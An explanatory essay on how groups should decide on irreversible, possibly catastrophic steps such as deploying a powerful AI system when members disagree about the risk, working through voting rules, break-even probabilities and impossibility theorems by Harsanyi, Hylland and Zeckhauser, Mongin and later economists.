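# Collective decisions about irreversible risks when voters disagree on how likely catastrophe is

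## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Groups sometimes have to decide whether to do something irreversible that might end in catastrophe. For example, a government might consider releasing a genetically modified organism into the wild, an army might consider testing a new kind of weapon, or a company's board might consider deploying an AI system more capable than any before it. Members usually disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, and they may also disagree about how bad it would be or what they stand to gain if all goes well. The group still has to turn these opinions into one decision, and the rule for doing so (a show of hands, a veto, an average of everyone's estimates, or deference to experts) can matter as much as the opinions do.

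In the simplest version of the problem, the group can either launch, which means taking the irreversible step now, or wait, which means keeping the option open. A voter's risk belief is the probability they assign to catastrophe if the group launches.

### Expected utility and the break-even probability

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how one person should choose under uncertainty. The person gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good that outcome is. For each option, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. They then take the option with the highest total.

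The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the same three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks them in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. The order in which people rank outcomes is therefore not enough to determine which choice is better. Everyone in a group may prefer success to waiting and waiting to catastrophe, agree on how likely catastrophe is, and still disagree about whether to launch.

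For a launch the sum is short. Let waiting be worth 0, a successful launch G and a failed one −L, and let p be the voter's risk belief. Then

expected utility of launching = (1 − p)G − pL,

which is zero when p = G / (G + L). This value is the voter's break-even probability: with a lower risk belief the voter prefers to launch, and with a higher one to wait. It depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain, so each voter can have a private scale of utility. That is convenient, because if utility measures a person's own preferences, as most decision theorists now assume, there is no clear way to say whether Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10.

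### Five voters with the same values

Suppose five voters each gain 1 if a launch succeeds and lose 99 if it fails. Each has a break-even probability of failure of 1%. They differ only in how likely they think failure is.

| Voter | Risk belief | Expected utility of launching | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.9 | launch |
| B | 0.1% | 0.9 | launch |
| C | 0.5% | 0.5 | launch |
| D | 5% | −4 | wait |
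| E | 20% | −19 | wait |

Under a simple majority the group launches, three votes to two. If a launch needs unanimity, the group waits, because waiting is the default (what happens if the group reaches no decision to change) and either D or E can veto a launch alone. A supermajority of four-fifths also leads to waiting. Or the group could skip the vote and pool its probabilities, which means turning five numbers into one. The average risk belief is 5.14%, more than five times the break-even probability, so on that basis the group should wait. (A geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them, comes out at about 0.9% and would just permit a launch.)

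All five voters want the same things to the same degree, and none of them has lied or miscalculated. Whether the launch goes ahead depends only on the choice of rule.

The rules can give different results because they give different weight to extreme beliefs. With shared values, a simple majority follows the middle voter, C, so E's belief could rise from 20% to 90% without changing the result. The average, however, changes with every belief. With five voters, it exceeds 1% when their beliefs add up to more than 5%, so any voter whose risk belief is above 5% can force the group to wait, even if the other four are certain that the launch is safe. Averaging therefore gives E nearly a veto, but no voter can force a launch.

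Of these rules, majority rule is the neutral one in a formal sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for a choice between two options, only majority rule gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when voters switch sides. A supermajority requirement with a default does not treat the options alike. According to the entry, this may be justifiable where there is a presumption in favour of one option, as there is for innocence in a jury trial. Much of the argument about irreversible risks is over whether they create such a presumption. May's theorem also takes only votes as input, so it makes no difference that D's estimate of the risk is fifty times A's.

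### Disagreement about facts, values and risk

If D's loss from a failed launch falls from 99 to 4 and nothing else changes, D's break-even probability rises to 1/5, or 20%. D still puts the risk at 5%, so launching now has an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 for D. D switches to supporting the launch, and the tally becomes four to one.

Four of the five voted to launch, but only three think the risk is below 1%. D's estimate of the risk is much closer to E's than to A's, even though D voted with A and E voted against launching. If a safety test convinced everyone that the true risk was 5%, A, B and C would switch to waiting and D would still vote to launch, so a vote of four to one for launching would become four to one against. A group that wants to know what its members believe about the risk has to ask about that separately from the vote.

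Full agreement can hide the same thing. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Half of them expect the bridge to bring in foreign goods and techniques that will end the old way of life, and they welcome that. The rest treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing it. The two groups agree only because their opposite beliefs offset their opposite values, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity. This casts doubt on the unanimity principle, which economists call the Pareto principle, that a group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. A benefactor who funds the bridge because everybody wants it has no consistent reason for building it.

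The five-voter example also draws the line between facts and values in slightly the wrong place, because a break-even probability depends on how good success would be, which is partly a question of fact. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models a society that can adopt an AI technology which raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. For one standard choice of values, the break-even probability is 4.9%. If the technology would also halve the yearly death rate, the break-even probability rises to 29%. Two people with these values who both put the risk at 10% should therefore vote differently if only one of them expects the lower death rate.

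In the same model, the break-even probability depends heavily on tolerance for risk. Economists describe this tolerance with a coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. For the same technology, Jones finds a break-even probability of 35% when the coefficient is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3. One implication is that the poor, to whom extra consumption matters more, would accept gambles that the rich would refuse.

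Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, run a similar calculation with growth of 30% a year and get a steeper fall, from about 45% at a coefficient of 1 to 0.28% at 1.5 and 0.001% at 2. At 2, their figure is about four thousand times smaller than Jones's, mostly because the two papers value being alive differently. Jones sets the scale so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with American estimates of the value of life. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, being dead is as good as living on a single unit of consumption a year, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 units. That makes a year of life worth some 47,000 years of consumption, which is hard to reconcile with how anyone behaves, so the 0.001% deserves less weight than Jones's 4.9%. Both papers calculate what a benevolent planner should do, given values that the economists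 chose, and neither measures what actual voters would accept.

Under expected utility, risk aversion is simply part of a person's values. Some philosophers think it is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin-flip between none and two. One of them cannot stomach a second cup. The other would enjoy it just as much as the first, but wants a large upside before giving up a guaranteed minimum. In expected utility theory the two look the same. The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, tells them apart by adding a function r for how much weight a person gives to the better outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes it comes to

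u(worse) + r(probability of the better) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

and if r leaves probabilities as they are, this is ordinary expected utility.

If C alone among the original five voters is cautious in this way, with r equal to the cube of the probability, C's break-even probability drops from 1% to about 0.33%. C, who puts the risk at 0.5%, now votes to wait, and launching loses its majority, even though no one's beliefs have changed, nor how much anyone values each outcome. Whether such caution is rational is disputed. A common objection is that people who choose this way may make plans and then refuse to carry them out. Most of the theory of group decisions uses expected utility, which is simpler, but a real voter may well resemble C.

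### What irreversibility adds

Nothing in the example so far depends on the launch being irreversible, a word with more than one meaning. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way and an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working never comes back. People usually have in mind the cost of reversing a loss, which is a matter of degree. A country can often pay to restore developed land, but it cannot bring back the dead. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or if what can be done is not enough. By that standard, a launch is irreversible if, should it go badly, nobody could afterwards restore the earlier situation, or enough of it.

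Permanence alone is no reason for alarm (losing a wisdom tooth is permanent), and waiting can also do permanent harm. Sunstein gives the example of cuts in fossil fuel use that push countries towards nuclear power, which has irreversible dangers of its own. Similarly, if a new technology would halve the death rate, some people would die because a group waited to launch it. But a group that waits this year can normally still launch next year, whereas it can't undo a launch. Economists call the value of this flexibility option value. The five-voter example sets the value of waiting at zero, so it leaves out both option value and the losses from delay.

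A majority can reverse an ordinary decision that turns out to be wrong, as when a parliament repeals a bad tax. This is part of what makes being outvoted tolerable. If A, B and C are wrong about the launch, there may be no second vote. Growiec and Prettner similarly argue that there is "no room for trial and error" in getting an AI system's goals right before it takes control of the world's key decisions.

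The winners also cannot compensate the losers. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Weil, a legal scholar, calls extinction a "practically non-compensable" harm, since nobody would be left to sue. Compensation can also fail well short of extinction. Weil notes in a commentary for LawAI that a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt whoever was liable, or leave no working legal system to enforce the award. A promise of damages therefore cannot replace a veto for D and E.

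The hardest problem is that the group may never find out who was right. If it could survive failures and launch twenty times, E would expect about four failures and A almost certainly none, so the group would soon learn whose estimate was better. With a single irreversible launch, a failure would favour E's risk belief over A's by 200 to 1, but it might leave nobody alive to learn from it. A success would favour A's by only 0.999 to 0.8, or about 1.25 to 1, and E could fairly reply that the group had been lucky. The group therefore has to choose its rule with very little feedback about whose beliefs deserve trust.

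### Where evidence can come from

Evidence about which rule to choose therefore has to come from elsewhere. Theorems show which requirements for a rule contradict one another, whatever the facts, but not which one to give up. Models of voting show how people with given beliefs and incentives would act when one option cannot be undone, and whether a majority would launch too early or too late, but the results are only reliable if the assumptions are sound. Moral argument is needed to decide who is entitled to a vote or a veto, especially among those who would bear the risk without sharing the gain.

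The remaining evidence is about actual people and institutions. Laboratory experiments show how groups vote when money is at stake, but the sums are too small for anyone to mind losing them much. Surveys and forecasts can measure how much people's risk beliefs differ, and between whom, but they are much less useful for determining whose beliefs are correct. Records of past decisions, including recent ones on deploying AI, show which rules institutions adopted and whether they followed them under pressure, but these records necessarily exclude any catastrophe that left no one to record it.

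## Theorems: why beliefs and values cannot both be combined by respecting unanimity

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group maximises expected utility, as each of its members does, and obeys the unanimity principle, it must judge its options by adding up its members' utilities. The proof assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. When members disagree on probabilities, such as the risk of a launch, the same two conditions lead to dictatorship or contradiction.

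### Harsanyi's theorem

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than a coin toss. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Compare two lotteries:

- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

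Ann has a one-half chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has a one-half chance of a strawberry in both, so neither of them minds which one they face. By the unanimity principle, the group should not mind either. Let V be the group's utility, and set it at 0 for the outcome where both get coconuts. Since the group maximises expected utility,

½V(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry).

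Doubling both sides, the outcome that pleases both people is worth exactly the sum of the two outcomes that please one. And if Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann has anything at stake, so the group must rank the options as Ann does. V(apple, coconut) is therefore Ann's own utility for an apple multiplied by some fixed weight. The same goes for Bob, which gives

V = (Ann's weight × Ann's utility) + (Bob's weight × Bob's utility).

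The theorem does not determine the weights, and philosophers still argue over whether these utilities measure well-being. Others deny that groups must maximise expected utility. For example, if two patients need the only dose of a medicine, many people think it better to toss a coin than to give it to one of them outright, but under a weighted sum with equal weights, the two options are equally good.

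For decisions about catastrophe, the more important weakness is the assumption that Ann and Bob both believe the coin is fair. If Bob thought it was biased towards tails, he would prefer the second lottery, where tails brings the strawberry, and the equation would no longer follow. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that Harsanyi's set-up lets people differ in what they want but not in what they believe, while much real disagreement is about how to reach shared goals.

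Economists distinguish between roulette, where the probabilities come with the game, and a horse race, where each bettor has to supply their own. The first launch of a new technology is much more like a horse race. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that the standard theory of horse-race cases comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. He showed that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a utility function and a set of probabilities. Two people can both meet these conditions and still have different probabilities.

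### What happens when probabilities differ

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) asked whether a group could decide as a rational individual does, by settling on probabilities and utilities separately and then maximising expected utility. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. The group also had to adopt any probability that all its members agreed on, and could never choose an option when every member preferred the same alternative. They proved that the only procedures that meet these conditions take the group's beliefs from one member alone.

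The impossibility remains even when beliefs and values need not be kept apart. Mongin showed this in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993, published as a journal article in 1995). He considered a single group with fixed opinions and required only that the group satisfy Savage's conditions and the unanimity principle.

To see why, suppose Ann thinks an event E has a probability of 80% and Bob thinks 20%, and that some prizes matter only to Ann and others only to Bob. The group assigns E some probability q. Harsanyi's theorem still applies to gambles whose odds everyone agrees on, so the group's utility is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's.

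1. Offer Ann a ticket that pays a prize worth 1 to her if E happens, and nothing otherwise. Ann is indifferent between the ticket and a certain gift worth 0.8. Bob doesn't care, so the group must be indifferent too.
2. To the group, the ticket is worth Ann's weight × q, and the gift is worth Ann's weight × 0.8. Either q is 80% or Ann's weight is zero.
3. Offer Bob the same kind of ticket. Bob is indifferent between it and a certain gift worth 0.2, and Ann doesn't care. Either q is 20% or Bob's weight is zero.
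4. q cannot be both 80% and 20%, so one of the two has a weight of zero.

If Bob's weight is zero, the group has Ann's beliefs and values, and Ann is a dictator. A stronger version of the unanimity principle rules out even this, leaving no possible rule. It says that a change must count as an improvement if it helps someone and leaves everyone else as well off as before. A gift to Bob that doesn't affect Ann would be such a change, but a group that gives Bob no weight is indifferent to it.

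The argument works only if Ann and Bob differ in both beliefs and values. If they had the same beliefs, steps 2 and 3 would give the same q. If they had the same values, no prize could matter to only one of them, and the argument requires such a prize. It therefore doesn't apply to the original five voters, who differ only in their risk beliefs. They can average those beliefs, apply the utilities they share, and never go against a unanimous preference.

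For larger groups, Mongin assumes that the members' probabilities or their utilities are affinely independent, which means roughly that nobody's can be built by adding, subtracting and rescaling the others'. For some versions of the unanimity principle he also assumes a minimum of agreement, which the group would have if everyone preferred a successful launch to a catastrophe. Beliefs would be dependent if, for example, a third person's were exactly halfway between Ann's and Bob's. Mongin shows that a non-dictatorial rule may exist in cases of dependence, but it would be odd for a group to rely on such a coincidence.

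A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns a rule that ranks every conceivable option, including tickets like Ann's and Bob's. A group choosing only between launching and waiting can respect unanimity on that choice without contradiction. The contradiction arises when the group tries to justify its choice by a general method that it would be willing to apply to every other choice.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

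Mongin's later paper on spurious unanimity explains the problem with the example of a bridge that all the citizens want, but for opposite reasons. Mongin argues that a preference carries no authority by itself, since it may be a mere taste or may overlook some of the consequences. An outside observer should be moved by the reasons behind the preference. Because the citizens' reasons contradict each other, they give the observer no grounds for building the bridge or for refusing to build it.

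The same thing happens in a numerical example. Suppose Ann and Bob own a house together. For each of them, sharing it is worth 0.6, owning it outright is worth 1, and losing it is worth 0. They consider staking it on a horse race, with Ann getting the house if the favourite wins and Bob getting it otherwise. Ann gives the favourite an 80% chance and Bob gives it 20%, so each thinks they have an 80% chance of winning the house.

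| | Bet | Keep sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann, by Ann's beliefs | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Value to Bob, by Bob's beliefs | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total, each by their own beliefs | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Total, by any shared belief | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Both want to bet. But exactly one of them will end up with the house, so the bet is worth 1.0 in total, whatever probability they might agree on. No shared belief would lead both to accept it, because Ann needs the favourite's chance to be above 60% and Bob needs it to be below 40%. A group that uses a weighted sum and a single belief could endorse the bet only by giving one of them more than 60% of the weight and leaning towards that person's view of the race. The theorem ends in dictatorship because the group has to favour someone in this way.

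Another example, from Gilboa and colleagues, is of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure of winning. At 85%, the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 for each of them, so both prefer to fight. But one will win and the other will die, so under any shared belief about who will win, their expected utilities sum to −4. The obituary *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020* mentions two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning. A launch could have the same structure if rival factions each expected to control the result.

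Mongin shows that in Savage's framework any difference in probabilities, however small, produces infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity when combined with opposite rankings of some pair of outcomes. Suppose Ann puts the risk of a failed launch at 6% and Bob puts it at 5%, and both give a spinner a 47% chance of landing on red. Ann wins a prize if the launch fails, or if it succeeds and the spinner lands on red. Otherwise Bob wins it. Ann's chance of winning is 50.18% by her own beliefs, and Bob's is 50.35% by his. Both therefore prefer this bet to tossing a fair coin for the prize, but only because they disagree about the launch.

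According to Mongin, the technical conditions of the impossibility theorem roughly guarantee that the unanimity principle applies to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one. The proof fails if the principle no longer covers the spurious ones.

### Which demand to give up

Mongin reports that most writers on the theorem would keep the group rational and give up the unanimity principle, at least in its general form. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa was already inclined to this view in 1968. He noticed that a panel of experts might all prefer one option while their average probabilities and average utilities favoured another, and he thought the averages were the better guide. Gilboa and colleagues apply the unanimity principle only where people agree on the relevant probabilities, and find that the group can then combine both beliefs and values without a dictator. They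 object to using the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not to the duel itself.

Economists of the ex post school respect unanimity about final outcomes but not about gambles. A group that follows this rule needs a probability of its own, and Mongin complains that the school does not explain where to find one. This is a large gap in the case of a launch, because the probability is what the members disagree about. Critics also doubt that there are any final outcomes. A "successful launch" is the start of an uncertain future about which people will have different beliefs and hopes, so unanimous approval of it may be as spurious as unanimous approval of the launch. Mongin finds this objection powerful. He thinks spurious unanimity can occur even under certainty. In another version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more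 comfortable. One faction wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each wants its own effect enough to accept the other effect, so both support the bridge.

The alternative is to keep unanimity and let the group be less rational than its members. It could add up everyone's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own beliefs. Ann and Bob would then bet, because betting totals 1.6 and sharing the house totals 1.2. But the same group ranks sharing (1.2) above either person having the whole house (1.0), so it accepts a bet that it is certain to consider a mistake, however the race turns out. If the step is irreversible, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards, which looks like a stronger reason for restricting unanimity than a general wish for groups to be consistent.

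Perhaps a milder relaxation would be to let the group leave some pairs of options unranked. Economists model this by giving a person a set of probabilities instead of one. The person prefers launching to waiting only if launching has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set, and has no settled view if the ranking depends on which probability is used. Earlier work had shown that the group's set must then lie inside the overlap of the sets of all members who carry any weight. If Ann's range for the risk is 3% to 10% and Bob's is 8% to 30%, the group can use 8% to 10%. If Bob's range starts at 15%, the two ranges don't overlap, and the group has to ignore either Ann or Bob.

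Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows for shades of plausibility as well. In his model each person attaches a number c(p) to every probability distribution p, with 0 for the most plausible and higher numbers for the less plausible. The person considers launching at least as good as waiting if, for every p,

expected utility of launching under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of waiting under p.

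The higher c(p) is, the easier the test is to pass, so implausible distributions rarely cause a failure. Nakamura proves that unless at least one distribution is among the most plausible for everybody, the group has to give someone a weight of zero. This holds even if the members' views are almost identical and each person finds the others' views nearly as plausible as their own. His proof assumes that for each person there is a pair of outcomes that matters to that person alone, as with Ann's and Bob's tickets.

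The result concerns perfect respect for unanimity, and departures from it can be kept small when people's beliefs nearly agree. In the house example, each person is 80% sure of winning, so if sharing is worth between 0.5 and 0.8 to each, both prefer to bet even though sharing gives a higher total. If each were only 51% sure, this conflict would arise only between 0.5 and 0.51, and the group would lose at most 0.02 in total by betting. The losses need not be small when beliefs about risk differ by a factor of two hundred, as those of voters A and E do.

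### Actual consent

Ann and Bob might reply that the house is theirs, that they are adults, and that they have agreed to bet knowing they disagree about the race. Someone who stopped them would be replacing their judgement with his own, and it is hard to see how a theorem about consistent preferences could justify that.

Mongin largely accepts this, because he separates the unanimity principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate if they come from the people. Decisions are different from preferences, so a president elected unanimously would still be legitimate even if some voters preferred another candidate and voted strategically. Mongin thinks votes cast for conflicting reasons are a problem for democratic sovereignty, but not one serious enough to call it into question. He adds that the practical issue is spurious majorities, which he considers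 familiar in Western democracies. The four-to-one vote to launch, in which D joined A despite putting the risk fifty times higher, was one of these.

The consent argument seems right within its limits, and it narrows what the theorems can prove. They count against a regulator or adviser who infers from everyone's support that a launch is a good idea, but they do not make a unanimous vote void. A vote that binds the voters may still be poor evidence that they chose wisely. Consent also covers only those who gave it, which is a severe restriction when the catastrophe would kill people who had no vote.

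Agreeing on a voting rule in advance and accepting whatever result it produces does not necessarily avoid this problem, because people can also agree on a rule for opposite reasons. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives an example in which some members of a group want to pass an amendment, the rest want to defeat it, and each camp believes that more than two-thirds of the voters are on its side. When someone proposes a two-thirds rule, everyone supports it because they expect to win, but at least one camp is wrong.

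Nakada and colleagues therefore look for rules that can be defended without relying on anybody's forecast. They measure how often each member can expect the group's decision to match their own preference. At a minimum, they require that at least one member get their way more than half the time, whatever the true distribution of opinion. Otherwise everyone would do at least as well under a rule that always did the opposite. A two-thirds rule can fail this test. Suppose there are nine voters, six votes are needed, and five randomly chosen voters favour each proposal. Every proposal fails, and each voter gets their way only four times in nine on average. If any distribution of opinion is possible, the rules that pass are exactly the weighted majority rules that never produce a tie, which include simple majority rule with an odd number of voters.

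But the test treats every defeat as equally bad, whether the group did something a member opposed or failed to do something the member wanted. In decisions about launches, the two are rarely equally bad. By their own estimates, voter E would lose 19 if the group launched, while voter A would lose only 0.9 if it waited.

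## Rules that restrict unanimity or combine probabilities

The impossibility theorems rely on a unanimity principle that applies even when people agree because of contradictory beliefs. Economists have proposed several narrower principles since 2004, and Ann and Bob's bet is a convenient test of each. Ann backs the favourite, Bob backs the rest of the field, and each is 80% sure of winning the house they share. Both therefore want to bet, even though the house is worth 1.2 to them in total if they share it and only 1.0 if one of them wins it.

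All the narrower principles let a group turn down the bet. They help much less when members disagree about whether to launch, because there is no unanimous preference to respect or ignore. The decision then depends on how the group combines its members' probabilities, and the standard methods give different results.

### Agreement on the relevant probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of the options being compared. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) write in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that, under this rule, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, also derive averaged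 beliefs, but from a different restriction on unanimity.

The summed utilities come from applying Harsanyi's argument to gambles whose odds nobody disputes. To see why the probabilities are averaged, suppose a launch could fail through a design flaw or through sabotage, with equally bad results. Ann puts the chance of a flaw at 6% and of sabotage at 2%, and Bob puts them at 2% and 6%. They agree that the total risk is 8%, so the rule covers any choice that depends only on whether the launch fails, and the group has to use 8% as well. Averaging gives 4% for each cause, which adds up to 8%. If the group instead took the geometric mean of Ann's and Bob's probabilities for each outcome, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%, it would get a total risk of 7.0% instead of the 8% they agree on.

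Ann and Bob disagree about the race, so under the 2004 rule the group doesn't have to bet just because they both want to. With equal weights, the group gives the favourite a 50% chance. The bet is then worth 0.5 to each of them, less than the 0.6 from sharing, so the group turns it down.

Pivato and Tchouante object that people sometimes agree on a probability only because each lacks information the other has. Suppose a launch ends in catastrophe if and only if two safeguards are both broken. Ann knows that the first is broken and thinks there is a 10% chance that the second is too. Bob knows that the second is broken and thinks there is a 10% chance that the first is too. Both therefore put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and if both have a break-even probability of 20%, both want to launch. The 2004 rule requires the group to respect this agreement, even though Ann and Bob's combined information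 makes catastrophe certain.

Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance. It is an awkward case for the 2004 rule because applying the rule requires knowing people's beliefs in some detail, and those details would reveal that Ann gives no probability to the first safeguard working and Bob gives none to the second. Averaging hides this, leaving the risk at 10% and giving 45% to each of two situations that either Ann or Bob has ruled out.

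Pivato and Tchouante also doubt that one theorem should settle both how to weigh people's interests, which is an ethical question, and what to believe, which is a question about evidence. They derive summed utilities from a much weaker principle, which covers only gambles on events like whether the ninth decimal place of tomorrow's temperature is even. People with very different forecasts will all give that event a probability of about one half. This principle doesn't determine how the group should form its beliefs. They prove separately that when each person has a single set of probabilities, averaging those probabilities follows from a unanimity principle for gambles with two prizes that everyone ranks the same way. A group can accept one theorem without the other.

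### One belief that would suit everyone

Gilboa and Schmeidler later returned to the subject with another economist, Larry Samuelson. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, would endorse a change if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone whom the change affects prefers it, judging by their own beliefs.
- There is some single set of probabilities under which all of them would still prefer it.

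These probabilities can be hypothetical. They need not belong to any member, or even lie between the members' beliefs, because the members might all be wrong in the same direction.

One of their examples is a start-up. Agnes thinks it has a 90% chance of making $10 million, and otherwise it will lose the initial $1 million. Barry thinks the chance of success is only 30%, but is willing to put up the money for half the profit. By his estimate, the deal is worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million to him. He would gain on average if the chance of success were anything above one in six, and Agnes risks nothing, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement: both would also accept it under many shared beliefs. The 2004 rule would not cover this case, because Agnes and Barry disagree about the relevant probability.

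Ann and Bob's bet fails the test, because no single belief about the race would lead both to accept it. A pure bet is a trade that moves money between people who faced no risk beforehand, and Gilboa and colleagues prove that no such bet can pass. They also show that when people make a trade that fails the test, a bookmaker who knows only their utilities can design a bet that would attract them and guarantee the bookmaker a profit.

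This test works well for bets, but in a launch everyone would usually gain from success and lose from failure. Any unanimous vote to launch then passes, because the most optimistic member's estimate of the risk is below everyone's break-even probability, so all would favor launching if they shared it. The test can stop a launch only if members benefit from different outcomes, as when rival factions each expect to control the result. Even Mongin's bridge would probably pass. If everyone thought it had a small chance of transforming the country, that could be enough to please the half who want change without putting off the half who want only the convenience.

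A stricter variant, which Gilboa and colleagues credit to Gayer, requires everyone to prefer the change under every member's beliefs. Suppose A puts the risk at 0.1% and has a break-even probability of 1%, while D puts it at 5% and has a break-even probability of 20%. Both want to launch, and the launch passes the no-betting test because both would still want it if the risk were 0.1%. It fails Gayer's variant, so the group need not launch, because A would want to wait if the risk were 5%. The variant seems the better safeguard for an irreversible step, although one very pessimistic member is enough to make a proposal fail it.

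Betting can sometimes protect the group. Wang (2019), in *A Pareto Criterion on Systemic Risk*, argues that sharing risks can spread a failure from one bank to the next, while betting can divide the financial system and contain the failure. Suppose two banks would each collapse after losing 4, and a loss of 10 is coming. If they share it equally, each loses 5 and both collapse. If one has agreed to bear all of it, the other survives. Most unanimity criteria don't account for this because they are applied to each person's risk separately. Weijia Wang's 2025 article in the *Journal of Economics*, *Preference aggregation with heterogeneous beliefs and catastrophe risk*, extends the problem of conflicting beliefs to catastrophes.

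### Shared values and ranges of belief

Another way to restrict unanimity is to look for agreement about values instead of probabilities. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) considers people who each hold a range of probabilities. In its example about European climate policy, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming at 10% to 50%, and the British government at 40% to 60%. If the European Commission respected every unanimous preference, it could use only the overlap, from 40% to 50%.

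Their common-taste principle requires the group to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone values the options' possible outcomes in the same way, apart from differences in scale. The group's utility is again a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The group's beliefs can be any set of probabilities within or between the members' ranges, so the Commission's can lie anywhere from 10% to 60%. These limits stay the same if the French range narrows to 10% to 30%, which leaves no overlap.

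Ann and Bob want opposite outcomes, so the principle doesn't require the group to accept their bet. The group can use any probabilities between 20% and 80%. The bet totals 1.0 under all of them, so a group that gives Ann and Bob equal weight still prefers sharing.

The principle is less decisive about the five voters in the original example, who put the risk at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 5% and 20% and all had a break-even probability of 1%. It lets the group use any range between 0.1% and 20%. If the group uses the whole range, it has no settled view, because launching is better at 0.1% and waiting is better at 20%. It could also choose 0.1% to 0.5% and launch, or 5% to 20% and wait.

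Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find another problem with the common-taste principle. Suppose a reform would be worth 30 to both Ann and Bob if events go well and −70 if they go badly, and the status quo is worth 0. The reform is at least as good as the status quo only if the chance of events going well is at least 70%. Ann puts that chance at 60% to 80%, and Bob at 20% to 30%, so neither is prepared to say that it is. Yet the common-taste principle lets the group adopt a belief of 80%, the top of Ann's range, and conclude that the reform is better.

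They close this gap by making the group take account of unexpressed judgements. For every combination of beliefs, one from each member's range, the group must keep at least one belief that lies between them. Ann's range includes 60% and Bob's includes 30%, so the group must keep a belief between 30% and 60%, where the reform looks bad. This would prevent a committee from selecting only the most convenient part of its members' ranges. It does little for the five voters because each gives a single number, which leaves only one combination, and any belief from 0.1% to 20% satisfies the requirement.

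Kurata and Nakamura also show that people with identical but imprecise beliefs can agree spuriously. Suppose the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other, and both give the first state a chance of 20% to 80%. Ann won't say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform is worth 10 to her if the chance is 80%. Bob won't either, because it is worth 10 to him if the chance is 20%. But the reform loses 40 in total in both states. If people's values can differ in this way, a general rule that respects such shared reluctance usually has to make one person a dictator over values, even when everyone has the same range of beliefs. So getting everyone to accept the same range of risk estimates would not be enough to make their agreement trustworthy.

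In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) questions whether beliefs should be averaged at all. One motivating example is a policymaker who hears from some experts that AI will be beneficial and from others that it could cause human extinction, and who worries that the experts' beliefs are distorted. Mudekereza proves that a planner who guards against such distortion, and follows a version of the common-taste principle, will adopt a single person's belief instead of combining several. The intuition is that a mixture of two models of the world is a statistical artefact, with less evidence behind it than either model. For example, none of the five voters believes their average of 5.14%. But if the group has to adopt one voter's belief, the decision to launch or wait depends on which voter it picks.

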